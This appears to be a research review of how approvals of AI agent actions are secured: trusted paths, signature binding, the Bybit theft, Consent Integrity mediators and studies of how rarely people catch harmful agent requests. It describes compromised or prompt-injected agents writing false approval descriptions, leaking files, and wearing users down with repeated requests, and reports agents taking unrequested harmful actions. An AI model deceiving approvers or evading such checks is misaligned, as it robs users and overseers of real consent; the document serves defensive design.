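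Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) propose in *Approve What, Exactly?* that an approval protects the user only if a compromised agent can't produce it and it applies to exactly the action that runs. Operating systems, digital signatures and banks each solved part of this problem long before AI agents existed.

### The trusted path

Any program that can draw on the whole screen can imitate a system message. Operating systems therefore reserve some signals for themselves. Windows always handles Ctrl-Alt-Del itself, and ordinary programs can't intercept it, so the user knows that the next screen comes from Windows. This is called a trusted path, a channel between user and system in which untrusted software can't display prompts or answer them.

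An agent's confirmation request should show the user what will really happen and ensure that the answer comes from the user. A chat message that ends "reply yes to continue" does neither, because the agent writes the question and anyone who can post in the chat can answer it. Moving the request to the user's phone protects the answer, but if the agent still supplies the text, the user is approving a description that may not match the action. Agents that operate the user's own mouse and keyboard might be able to click "Approve" themselves. Weng considers the path between user and system weakest in a plain terminal on a shared machine and strongest on a separate device.

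### What you see is what you sign

A digital signature is a number that a device computes from a file and a secret key. If anyone changes a single character of the file, the signature no longer matches. This property, called binding, means that the approval is valid only for the exact thing the person approved.

But people read a file through a program, which can display the same file differently at different times. For example, a word-processing document may contain a field that shows today's date, so a signed letter can display a new date every day while its signature stays valid. The requirement that the display match the signed content is known as "what you see is what you sign", and Weng notes that attacks on the appearance of signed documents have repeatedly violated it.

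Strong binding can make a false display more damaging, because the signature then proves that someone approved a thing they never saw.

Hardware wallets are designed to meet this requirement for cryptocurrency transactions. A hardware wallet is a small device that holds the owner's secret key and has its own screen. Transaction details go straight from a protected chip to that screen, so malicious software on the owner's computer can't alter them on the way. The owner reads and approves the details on the device.

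### How Bybit's signers approved a theft

On 21 February 2025, Ben Zhou, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, and two other executives had to approve what looked like a routine transfer from one company account to another. Half an hour after Zhou approved it, his chief financial officer called to say that all the ether in the account was gone, according to Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a syndicated New York Times article. MSMT, a group of eleven governments that monitors sanctions on North Korea, puts the loss at $1.46 billion and attributes the theft to a North Korean hacking group.

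Bybit collected the signatures through Safe{Wallet}, another company's web application. The attackers had broken into a Safe developer's computer and altered the application so it worked normally until Bybit was about to move money from this account. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) concludes that the web page probably showed the signers the transfer they intended. Their wallets received a different transaction, which handed control of the account to the attackers.

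The network carried out exactly what the three people had signed, so the binding worked but didn't prevent the theft. Requiring three signatures didn't prevent it either, because all three signers relied on the same web application. MSMT describes a similar theft of about $230 million from the Indian exchange WazirX in July 2024. That transfer needed four signatures, three of them from WazirX, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the three WazirX devices. Security researchers suspect that the attackers altered the requests before they reached the signers.

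Bybit's signers also had hardware wallets, which are designed for this situation. In Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, Andrew Fierman of Chainalysis, which helped investigate, says the signers approved the transaction without verifying its full details on the device. His account may be accurate, but the check was harder than he makes it sound.

Rivas and colleagues don't know which kind of display the signers had. Some hardware wallets can show this sort of request field by field, which the industry calls clear signing. With others, the owner has to sign blind, without a readable version. Rivas and colleagues reconstructed what a field-by-field display would have shown for the intended transaction and for the false one. Both contained long strings of unreadable data and were easy to confuse. The most important difference was in a field called "operation", which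 contained a 1 in the false transaction instead of the usual 0. Even an expert who noticed the 1 might have accepted it, because Bybit had deliberately made a transaction of that type in January.

At least one display may therefore have been truthful, but recognizing the theft in it would still have taken unusual knowledge. Ledger's *Learning from the Bybit Safe Attack* recommends giving every approver a separate device that shows readable details sent over a channel independent of the web application. Ledger sells such devices, but the advice follows from the facts of the case. Rivas and colleagues suggest a cheaper option: Bybit could have used a simpler wallet that made only plain transfers, and the device could then have described each one in terms a person understands.

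Agent designers have the same option. A tool that sends one message to one address is far easier to describe truthfully than a tool that runs any command the agent writes.

### Tying a code to an amount and a payee

European banks faced this problem on a larger scale and with less expert users. An ordinary one-time code proves that the customer is present, but it doesn't specify which payment they want. If malicious software swaps the payee, the customer types in the code and approves the wrong payment.

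The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2017) ties the payer's confirmation to the actual payment through "dynamic linking". For the remote payments it covers, the bank must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. It must also generate an authentication code specific to both, which becomes invalid if either changes. When the tenant pays €900 in rent, for example, the bank shows "€900" and the landlord's name and generates a code for that combination. If someone then changes the payee or raises the amount to €9,000, the bank must reject the code. The bank also must not accept a code more than once, so nobody can reuse it for a second payment.

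Another clause, which would have been relevant to Bybit, requires the bank to protect the integrity of the information it displays to the payer from the time the code is generated until it is used. Linking the code to the actual payee does little to protect the payer if the screen shows a different one. If the payer starts and approves a payment on the same phone, the regulation also requires separate secure environments on the phone and checks that nobody has altered its software.

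The rule is practical for payments because two facts describe most of what matters about them, but no two facts do the same for an email. A code tied only to the recipient and the file name would be the same whether a file called "move-in details" contained the tenant's new phone number or their salary. Approval of an agent's action therefore has to cover every argument, including the contents of attachments.

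The regulation also lets banks skip the procedure for some payments, such as those of up to €30 (within cumulative limits) and those to payees on a list the customer has approved. These exemptions are standing rules, and the customer must complete the full procedure to create or change the list.

### Letting the user's own gesture grant access

In 2012, Roesner, Kohno and colleagues suggested eliminating most permission requests in *User-Driven Access Control*. When someone presses a camera button in an app, they have already shown that they want a photo, so a question about camera access is redundant. But the system can't determine what a button drawn by the app means, so the researchers proposed that the system supply the button, which they call an access control gadget. The app positions the button, and pressing it gives the app one photo.

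The gadget needs a trusted path, and Roesner and colleagues spell out what that takes:

- The app can't change what the gadget looks like beyond a few fixed options, such as colour.
- The gadget works only while all of it is visible.
- It must have been visible in the same place for at least 200 milliseconds, so that it can't appear under a finger already on its way down.
- Only physical input counts, so the app can't press the button itself.

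The gadget also ties the gesture to one operation. *AWare* points out that if a system allowed whatever request came right after a click, a malicious app could make its request first and use a click meant for another app.

Roesner and colleagues built a prototype and estimated that their design would have eliminated 36 of the 44 published Chrome flaws that concerned access to users' own data and devices, and 25 of the 26 in Firefox. They also examined 100 popular Android apps and judged that only five needed permanent access to something the user owned. In a survey of 186 people, most thought that an app could not use the camera or send a text before they pressed the relevant button, and that it shouldn't be able to. The design matched these beliefs, although Android at the time allowed apps to do both without a button press.

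People use agents largely to avoid pressing every button, which limits how far the idea applies to agents. It could still protect a few kinds of data. If the agent could open financial and identity documents only after the tenant had picked them in a system window, the tenant would have to select the passport scan before the agent could email it. The bank-statement attack would fail earlier, when the agent needed the statements, because a tenant who is announcing a date would wonder why they were needed. However, the agent couldn't find such documents by itself.

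Roesner and colleagues do not try to stop users from mistaking a malicious app for a genuine one, or to control what an app does with data once it has it. They also accept that a dishonest developer could persuade people to press a genuine gadget for the wrong reason. An agent that repeats an attacker's words could mislead users in the same way, for example by saying "Please select your passport so that I can complete the notice."

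### Consent Integrity

Weng's paper, published in June 2026, brings the trusted path and the signature requirement together for agents. It defines a property called Consent Integrity, which has four conditions:

1. **Truthful rendering.** Trusted software outside the agent works out what to show from the action itself and doesn't rely on the agent's description.
2. **Faithfulness.** The display includes the facts about the action that matter for security, even if the command disguises them. Weng's list covers network destinations, running downloaded code, reading passwords or keys, irreversible destruction, gaining higher privileges, and writing files outside the agent's workspace.
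3. **Trusted path.** The agent can't draw on, cover or answer the channel that carries the request and the user's reply.
4. **Binding to execution.** No other action can run under the approval.

None of them works without the others. Without the fourth, for example, the tenant could approve a truthful request for the harmless email, and the agent could still send the passport.

Reliable confirmations are harder to provide for agents than for hardware wallets, for two reasons. A wallet's trusted component draws the display, but in many agents the component under attack does. Also, a wallet transaction is usually readable after a little decoding (Bybit's was an exception), while a coding agent's command may hide its effect in encoded text or a separate script.

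Weng addresses the first difficulty with a mediator, a separate program between the agent and everything the agent can affect. The mediator receives the actual command, removes padding, undoes common encodings, and opens any script the command would run. It then looks for the facts in the second condition and writes the request from what it finds. If the agent's own explanation appears, it is labeled as untrusted. In one of Weng's examples, the agent says a command applies recommended editor settings, but the mediator's request shows the name of a server and the fact that the command runs code from the network.

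The second difficulty has no complete solution, because no program can work out the effect of every possible command. Weng therefore weakens the second condition. The mediator must show every relevant fact it can soundly extract, and if it can't classify something, it must mark it as "uninspectable" or high-risk. This rule is meant to prevent a "silent approval bypass", in which a dangerous action runs although the mediator neither showed the danger nor warned that it couldn't explain the action. Such a warning gives the user a reason to refuse. Without it, the user could assume that the mediator had found no danger.

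The facts on Weng's list suit commands better than messages. For the bank-statement email, a mediator could satisfy the list by truthfully showing the landlord's address and the attachment "move-in details", without mentioning the bank statements. To mention them in its request, the mediator would also need the provenance labels of an information flow system. Weng's prototype tracks where some files come from, but mainly to recognise downloaded code.

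### Binding an approval with a hash

To bind the approval, the mediator computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the whole action. Any change to the action produces a different fingerprint, and finding a second action with the same one is practically impossible. When the user approves action A, the mediator stores its hash, h(A). When the agent asks to run an action A′, the mediator allows it only if

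h(A′) = h(A)

Before hashing, the mediator puts the action in a standard form so irrelevant differences in layout don't cause refusals. The hash has to cover everything that matters. If it covered only the name "move-in details", the agent could change the file after the user approved it.

Kodathala and colleagues built a more complete version, in which a gateway on a separate computer holds the call. The gateway creates the approval card from the call's arguments and sends it to the user's phone, where a passkey (a secret key stored on the phone) signs the call's hash. The gateway then runs its own stored copy of the call, so the agent cannot substitute a different one. Each approval expires and works only once. The researchers used Tamarin, a program that checks security protocols, to prove that an approval is valid only for the call that was signed and can be used only once, under three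 stated assumptions.

One of those assumptions is that the approval page shows the real action. The passkey signs the hash but doesn't display it, so the user has to rely on what the page shows. If somebody took over that page, the result would be much like what happened at Bybit.

Current products often don't bind the user's approval to the action that runs. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten agent runtimes and could measure binding in eight. In four of those, the action could change after approval. They judged that none of the ten produces an approval record that an outsider could verify. Such a record would matter in a dispute about what the user had agreed to.

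### What the prototype caught and what it cost

Weng tested the prototype on two public collections written by other people. One documents ways to abuse ordinary command-line tools, for example to read protected files, and yielded 1,330 commands. The other explains normal use and contains 28,798 example commands for 6,503 tools.

| Prototype's response | Abuses of ordinary tools | Normal commands |
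|---|---|---|
| Asks, and names a danger | 30.5% | 8.9% |
| Asks, and marks the command uninspectable | 59.5% | 87.0% |
| Lets the command pass without asking | 10.0% | 4.1% |

The prototype asked for confirmation on 90% of the abuses, but for two thirds of those the prompt showed only that it couldn't interpret the command. It also asked about 95.9% of the normal commands, so users could learn nothing useful from the appearance of a prompt alone. The word "uninspectable" was more common among normal commands than among abuses, presumably because the abuses involve well-known tools and many of the normal examples come from obscure ones. Prompts that named a danger were more informative, because their rate was more than three times as high among abuses as among normal commands. Some of the normal commands that got such a prompt do delete files or use special privileges.

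Both weaknesses come from the trust list, the set of tools whose commands can pass without a prompt if the analyser finds nothing wrong. 83.4% of the normal commands were marked uninspectable only because their tool wasn't on the list, so adding tools would remove many of these prompts. But every abuse that passed silently used a tool that was on the list, so a longer list would also let more abuse through. Shortening it has the opposite effects. Weng concludes that a mediator that examines only the command can reduce one weakness only by making the other worse. Claude Code's approval list had the same problem when it let the ping command send secrets out without a prompt.

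Neither percentage predicts what would happen in practice. Programmers run a few common tools over and over, so a sensible trust list would probably spare them many of the prompts. Of the 133 commands that make up the 10% that passed, 85 wrote to temporary folders, eight were basically harmless, and 21 were abuses that the analyser failed to detect inside tools it trusted. Those 21 are only 1.6% of the collection, but an attacker who finds one command that passes can use it every time, and Weng assumes that attackers know the whole design.

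The prototype's position on the curve improved when better detection of writes to sensitive places and of attempts to read passwords, along with a few related changes, cut silent passes from 15% to 10%. Weng compares this work to a treadmill because new abuses will need new rules. An earlier version let nothing through on Weng's own test cases but missed common abuses, which is a good reason to test on cases that other people have collected.

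Emails should be easier to inspect than commands when the tool has separate fields for recipient, text and attachment, because there is little to decode. A mediator should therefore rarely have to mark an email as uninspectable, though Weng didn't test this.

### What Weng assumed and what others have tested

Weng built the analyser, the software that writes the request, and the hash check. The hash check refused all three attempts to swap an action after approval, which shows that the code works as designed. Two other parts, the trusted path and total mediation, exist only as specifications. Total mediation means that the agent can act only through the mediator. It would need sandboxing by the operating system, and if the agent found a way around the mediator, every other guarantee would fail. The tests involved no commercial agent and no human users.

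Kodathala and colleagues' gateway stopped every attempt to change or reuse an approved action in 27,108 scripted trials and 609 attack pairs adapted from the AgentDojo benchmark. Approvals that weren't tied to a specific action allowed every attempt. The gateway's protection depends on every consequential action passing through it.

The researchers also tested the display on a simulated user who compares the request with the task. False descriptions by the agent fooled this simulated user 54% of the time, and the gateway's card reduced that to 3%. Fifteen language models, judging the requests instead, caught 30% of attacks when they saw the agent's descriptions and 98% when they saw the card. With the card, they also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material.

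Using a phone instead of a trusted display on the agent's own computer made no measurable difference. That result probably depends on what the experiments covered, since a separate device should matter most when an attacker controls the whole computer. The card also gave little protection against repeated requests. When a compromised agent kept sending them, a simulated human eventually approved a harmful one in 45% to 60% of trials, even with limits on how many requests the agent could send.

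Simulated users read whatever the researchers program them to read, so these figures show how much information a truthful card makes available, not how often people would use it. Weng makes the same distinction for Consent Integrity, which guarantees that the display is faithful but not that the person looking at it understands it.

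## How often do people catch a harmful action when an agent asks?

Real people may pay less attention to a confirmation request than simulated users do. Several research teams have shown people an agent's ordinary requests, or had them watch an agent work, and measured how many harmful actions they caught. The results range from one in twenty to more than four in five. Much of that variation comes from what the participants expected and what the researchers counted as a catch.

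### One dangerous command in a long session

In August 2026, Anthropic published the largest controlled experiment, the one behind its switch to auto mode. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 people for a coding study in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the participant approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so nothing dangerous ran if they did.

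Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command, and the other 86.4% approved it. Auto mode's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. People blocked just six commands that the reviewer would have allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943.

These violations were local and obvious, so testers only had to read and understand the command to catch them. Even more people would presumably have missed the problem with an attachment like "move-in details".

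Testers also did worse as sessions went on, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. The reviewer's rate stayed the same. The drop is consistent with habituation, but part of it may reflect which testers saw the late commands. Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when to make the swap. If testers who clicked quickly were more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt, the late figures would include more people who were careless from the start.

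The artificial setting could have affected the result in either direction. The testers had no code or data of their own to lose, which may have made them more willing to approve. But people who know they are being evaluated tend to be more careful. It's also unclear how much the testers knew about commands. Anthropic's article calls them professional testers, but the caption of its chart, as described on Willison's blog, calls them developers.

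Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome, since it built the reviewer and promotes auto mode as a way to get more work done. More importantly, it doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the reviewer blocked in the experiment, so we can't compare how often each approved legitimate commands. At Gusto, an Anthropic customer, about 10% of sessions include a block, so the reviewer doesn't block everything. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but points out that it would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

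Even allowing for all this, the human result is still poor. The true rate would have to be almost four times what the vendor recorded for even half of the testers to have caught the command.

### What people do at their own desks

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. This is weak evidence that they miss harmful actions, because most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, and someone who read every one carefully would also approve nearly all of them.

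Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. This figure doesn't measure how often people catch attacks, since they presumably reject most of these plans because they want something different. But it does show that people who approve nearly every command will read a proposal and reject it when the question is whether the agent is about to do what they want. Plans also appear less often than permission prompts, and reading one doesn't require knowing what a command does.

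Many users have arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that allows certain commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. So the 97% covers only the prompts that people had not switched off.

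Anthropic also had a model check real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment in one respect, because users chose their own mode, and people who do riskier work may prefer to approve each step themselves.

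Developers report similar behavior. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents about seven kinds of action, and 64% said they often approve at least one kind without close review. For individual kinds, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools, which is how data usually leaks.

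Developers who said they closely review most or all of the code an agent writes were about as likely as the rest to often approve some kind of action without a close look (61% against 67%, a difference that could easily be chance). Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to do this than those who didn't (70% against 43%). Wu and colleagues suggest that heavy users both hear about more incidents and approve more actions without looking, but they still found a difference after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents.

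Developers who inspect the exact changes an agent has made to a file were less likely to approve destructive commands or requests to read secrets without looking closely. All of these findings are self-reported and come from volunteers rather than a representative sample. Most of what the developers approved without a close look was probably harmless, so such an approval doesn't necessarily mean they approved something harmful.

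### A game in which every third command is a threat

People did much better in a browser game where they approved or denied a coding agent's commands. scalex.dev's *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?* introduced the game, which tests how well players can tell dangerous commands from benign ones in 60 seconds. According to *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, a follow-up on scalex.dev by the game's developer, people have played it more than 40,000 times and made 409,000 decisions. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player missed one threat in three.

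Players were best at spotting obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes everything on the computer, and missed only 11.7% of them. They missed 35% of the commands that reach beyond the project, for example to read a file of access keys. Reading a file is less alarming than deleting everything because it looks like an ordinary part of an agent's work.

The most successful threat was the command "npm run analyze", which 64.7% of players approved. It runs whatever script the project's settings file lists under "analyze". In the game, the agent's history log showed that script directly above the request, including a part that sent data to an outside server. Two similar commands, "setup" and "deploy", were also among the eight most missed threats. Players missed these three commands 52.5% of the time overall, compared with 28.4% for other attempts to steal data or run hostile code.

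This is the closest the game comes to the bank-statement email. The name looked harmless, and a player could recognise the threat only by connecting the request with the log. Showing the facts on the same screen was evidently not enough for most players. But they made about ten decisions in a 60-second play, which left about six seconds for each, far less than Hossain and colleagues' participants spent on a full history. So the game can't show whether people with more time would overlook the script, and experiments that vary the content of the prompt are a better test of that.

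Players also blocked many harmless commands. They refused 45% of requests to clear out a folder of generated files, a routine task for programmers, and 59% of requests to use a company's internal source of software packages. Some commands had no clear right answer. Players disagreed most about one that displays a personal settings file, which is harmless unless the developer keeps passwords there, in which case it leaks them.

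About 35% of players caught every threat, though only three or four of the ten commands in a typical play were threats. Just 20.8% caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

### Why players caught five times as many threats

Players stopped about 66% of threats, while Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6%. The simplest explanation is that the players were looking for threats, which was the only purpose of the game, whereas the testers were doing a coding task and didn't know that one of the prompts was a trap.

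The share of commands that are threats matters just as much. Someone who expects a third of commands to be dangerous has good reason to refuse whenever they are unsure. A player who refused half of all commands at random would stop half the threats, while one who refused 3%, the share that Claude Code's users refuse, would stop 3%. Players blocked many harmless commands, which suggests that some of their success came from this kind of wariness. The game also penalized each mistake immediately by freezing for a couple of seconds.

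Time pressure probably had the opposite effect. Players missed more threats towards the end of a play, when the clock was running out, according to scalex.dev. They would presumably have caught more with time to think, so the effect of being warned and of seeing so many threats may be even larger than the gap between the two figures.

Both sources have weaknesses. The players chose to take part, many after a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, and one person could play many times. An agent's user normally gets no warning, and harmful requests are far rarer than one in three. Anthropic's experiment is closer to those conditions, but its testers had nothing at stake.

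### Noticing that the agent has gone wrong

Most people who use an agent for email or travel will never see a shell command. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested 303 people on more varied work, such as choosing the best candidate from a set of CVs, answering email, or booking a trip. Each person did three tasks with an agent that an attacker had manipulated. In the email task, the agent sent private information in a reply and then deleted the message. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable.

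Participants got one of three kinds of warning. They noticed something in 8.6% of cases with a single warning at the start, 20% with a reminder next to each of the agent's replies, and 25% with a dialog that interrupted them when the agent's output was suspicious. Fewer could describe what had happened, from 2.7% with the opening warning to 17.2% with the dialog.

The last condition is the most like a confirmation. The dialog appeared because something was wrong, and people had to acknowledge it before continuing, but in three quarters of cases they still reported nothing odd. The dialog helped most when the problem was easy to check. It raised the detection rate from 9.8% to 50% in the web search task, but only from 9.3% to 15% in the email task, probably because checking an email's authenticity takes more work. Some people found the warnings reassuring. One IT professional who had missed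 the attack said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety".

The perceived risk of a task made little difference either. Li and colleagues' participants rated the medical report as the most dangerous task, at 4.33 out of 5 for severity, but noticed only 7.3% of the attacks on it. Salerno and colleagues, by contrast, concluded from their interviews that people watch an agent more closely when a task feels risky.

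Li and colleagues emphasize their finding that IT professionals noticed less than other people, which they call the "Expert's Paradox". With the opening notice, the rates were 6.8% for IT professionals and 9.6% for others, and the gaps in the other two groups were similarly small. Differences this small could be chance, so it's safer to conclude that technical expertise didn't help.

The detection rates are generous because Li and colleagues counted "unsure" answers as noticing. They describe the rates as shares of participants, but the numbers fit shares of tasks better, at three tasks per person. This would also explain why they elsewhere count 85 people, or 28%, as having noticed an attack. They say they assigned 101, 103 and 99 people to the three warnings, but their results list groups of 183, 60 and 60. Until someone explains that difference, the comparison between warnings is less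 certain than the finding that detection was low overall. Every task contained an attack, so we can't tell how many people would have reported something odd about an agent that was working properly.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, found what looks like a much better result when people watched an agent work. They built 16 websites, each with one manipulative design, such as a box already ticked in the site's favour or a question worded to confuse. Twenty-two people each did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's browser agent Operator on the other eight. When supervising, they watched a recording, which they could pause, let run to show approval, or skip to show disagreement. Nobody told them that the study was about manipulation.

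Across the 16 designs, people avoided the manipulation an average of 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when supervising an agent. They did better when supervising on ten designs, equally well on four and worse on two. Tang and colleagues attribute the improvement to caution, because participants often stopped a task when the agent did something unexpected.

Operator itself deserves some of the credit, however. In an earlier phase of the study it had worked through the same sites without a supervisor, avoiding eleven of the manipulations and stopping to ask the user about the other five. On those eleven, supervisors hardly ever went wrong. On the five where Operator had needed an answer, they avoided the manipulation only 54% of the time on average. That is still better than the 33% that people managed alone on the same five, but it is a less comforting figure than 85%. (All of these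 averages are rough, since only about eleven people faced each design in each condition.)

One of the five was a site that made registration look compulsory when it was optional. Supervisors avoided registering 25% of the time, while people working alone avoided it 40% of the time. Participants were used to websites that demand an account, so this one didn't seem odd to them. An attacker who claims that move-in notices require identification relies on the same kind of familiarity.

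People also reported noticing fewer manipulative designs when supervising the agent than when working alone, and several looked only at the product the agent had picked. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Thirteen of the 22 had to guess why the agent had done something. People could often stop a bad action without understanding what was wrong with it, but this works only when the action looks unexpected, and the bank-statement email does not look unexpected.

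### Checking what the agent has produced

People might do better examining finished work than following an agent step by step. Zhang, Guo and Li (2024) tested this with messages in *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*. They used drafts by older models such as GPT-3.5 that revealed private details without any attack. Each of 300 Americans received one scenario, wrote their own message, read the agent's version, and said which they preferred or whether both were good. In one scenario, the agent's update to colleagues mentioned the user's money troubles. In another, its reply to a question about work from the user's mother included confidential business information.

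Nearly half of the participants (48%) preferred the agent's draft to their own or thought both were good. The researchers brought up privacy only later, when they asked which details would be harmful to share. Participants' own drafts had disclosed an average of 15.7% of the details they judged harmful. The messages they favoured disclosed 38.4% if only a clear preference for the agent's draft counts as accepting it, and 55% if "both are good" counts too.

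The other 52% rejected the draft, but only 28.3% of all participants both rejected it and gave privacy as a reason. Many of the others who rejected it objected to something else, such as the tone, and would presumably have accepted the same leak in a message that sounded more like them. Counting refusals can therefore overstate how many people noticed the problem.

Zhang and colleagues think the problem could be worse in practice, because writing a message first makes people think about what belongs in it, and an agent's user skips that step. However, people rated the details as harmful after the researchers had spelled out who would learn what, which makes almost any detail look more sensitive. The models are out of date, but the findings about human readers may still hold.

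Programmers also often miss mistakes in finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people build small pieces of software with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which violated a requirement but passed the automatic checks. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 79% of the tasks where they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking them whether they were sure would not have helped much.

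Some other tasks contained a defect that made the checks fail visibly. People caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after such a failure, but only one of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The second group is very small, but if the result holds, the alertness that follows a visible failure mostly fades after one correct task. With an agent that is nearly always right, it would usually have faded before the next defect.

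People can miss an agent's mistakes even when they have a detailed record of its steps. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company used a browser agent that displayed its plan, actions and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 answers were wrong. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three of those six users noticed.

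In a second small study, people who wrongly accepted an answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. This is a particular danger with planted instructions, because searching the mailbox, opening a document and attaching a file are all reasonable steps for an email about a move. A tenant who judges the steps by how sensible they look may become more confident in a bad email. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues later built a clearer display, which helped people find errors faster but didn't make them meaningfully more accurate overall.

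### The detection rates side by side

The table leaves out surveys and usage data, which don't contain a known number of harmful actions.

| Study | People and expertise | Share of harmful cases | What people caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers, probably with programming experience | One prompt per session | 13.6% blocked; about 17% early, 5% after 50 prompts |
| scalex.dev | Players of more than 40,000 games, probably mostly programmers | About 34% of commands | About 66% blocked |
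| Li and colleagues | 303 people, mostly graduates, 39% in IT | Every task | Noticed in 8.6% to 25% of cases, depending on the warning |
| Tang and colleagues | 22 adults, no technical background required | Every task | 85% avoided when supervising, 72% when working alone |
| Zhang and colleagues | 300 American adults | Every draft | 28.3% rejected the draft and mentioned privacy |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 people who knew Python, mostly intermediate | A third of tasks had silent defects | 39% of silent defects fixed |

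The results in the last column measure different things. A player can block a command on a hunch, and a supervisor can avoid a manipulation only because the agent avoided it. Li and colleagues' participants did badly even though they only had to say afterwards that something might have been odd, which is easier than stopping it in time.

The studies by Li, Tang, Zhang and their colleagues are the most relevant to people without technical knowledge. But Li and colleagues' sample was unusually well educated, and none of the three studies measured how people answer a mixture of harmful and harmless confirmation requests. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) comes closer because its 113 non-expert participants dealt with both kinds.

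The results for programmers don't transfer directly to tenants. A tenant can't judge a shell command, but may judge an email about their own home better than a paid tester judges a command in somebody else's project. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, advanced Python programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, so knowing the subject seems to help. Tenants know what they asked for and what their landlord is entitled to know. But Zhang and colleagues' participants knew their scenario comparably well and could read the whole message in plain English, and most of them still didn't object to the leak.

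## Does showing origin, history and consequences improve decisions?

Most participants in these studies had little help working out what an action would do, so the results don't show that a better confirmation would also fail. Hossain and colleagues tested this most directly. They showed four groups requests from the same set of scenarios, gave each group a different amount of information, and counted how many harmful and harmless requests each group approved. Their interface, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, follows four principles: quote the user's original restriction, show the exact pending action, state its combined effect with the earlier steps, and let the user check that statement. The system should also check again if the tool, file or recipient changes after the user has looked at the request, and show any gaps in the record.

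### How the ledger arrives at a consequence

Software outside the agent records every tool call with its actual arguments and effects. It also keeps a graph of which files the agent derived from which others, where it copied them, and who gained access. When the agent writes a new file z′ from the inputs z₁ to zₖ, the file inherits all their sources:

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

L(z) is the lineage of z, meaning everything z came from. Like the labels in information flow control, it is conservative, so it can include sources from which the agent copied nothing.

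Before an action with outside effects, a monitor compares the expected result with what the user has allowed. It returns one of three verdicts:

- "Unknown" if the record of the relevant steps is incomplete.
- "Violation" if the record is complete and the action would break the user's restriction.
- "Allowed" otherwise.

Without the first verdict, an action with half its history missing could pass as harmless.

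In the invoice scenario, the auditor is allowed to have only totals. A full log shows the agent selecting the raw rows and, further down, the request to send the report. The ledger's consequence statement connects the two.

Lineage alone isn't enough to decide this case, because a legitimate file of totals also comes from raw rows. The monitor and the person both have to check what the agent did with those rows. Someone who read "built from raw invoice rows" above a file of correct totals might well refuse to send it.

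### Four versions of the same request

The 80 participants were unpaid volunteers recruited through social media, and 20 were assigned to each version of the confirmation. After two practice rounds, each person approved or denied 12 requests, six of them harmful, for a total of 960 decisions. The requests concerned email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, and some came at the end of a 12-step task.

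| What the confirmation showed | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | Comprehension questions right | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16 seconds |
| Exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23 seconds |
| Original restriction and full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 39 seconds |
| The ledger: the same facts, joined in a consequence statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33 seconds |

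People refused 37 more of the 120 harmful requests with the ledger than with the short description, but only seven more of the 120 harmless ones. The ledger therefore mostly improved their judgement rather than just making them more suspicious.

People would still refuse many harmless requests when attacks are rare. With every version, about 85% of the requests that people refused were harmful, but half of all requests in the experiment were harmful. If one request in a thousand were harmful and people kept refusing at the same rates, they would refuse roughly 180 harmless requests for each attack they stopped. This ratio would be about the same for the ledger and the short description, although the ledger would stop more attacks. People would be unlikely to put up with this for long, and once they began to approve more readily, they would presumably miss more attacks.

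### More facts, or the same facts better arranged?

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points when people saw the full log instead of the short description, and by another 8.3 points when they saw the ledger, which organized the same facts around the consequence.

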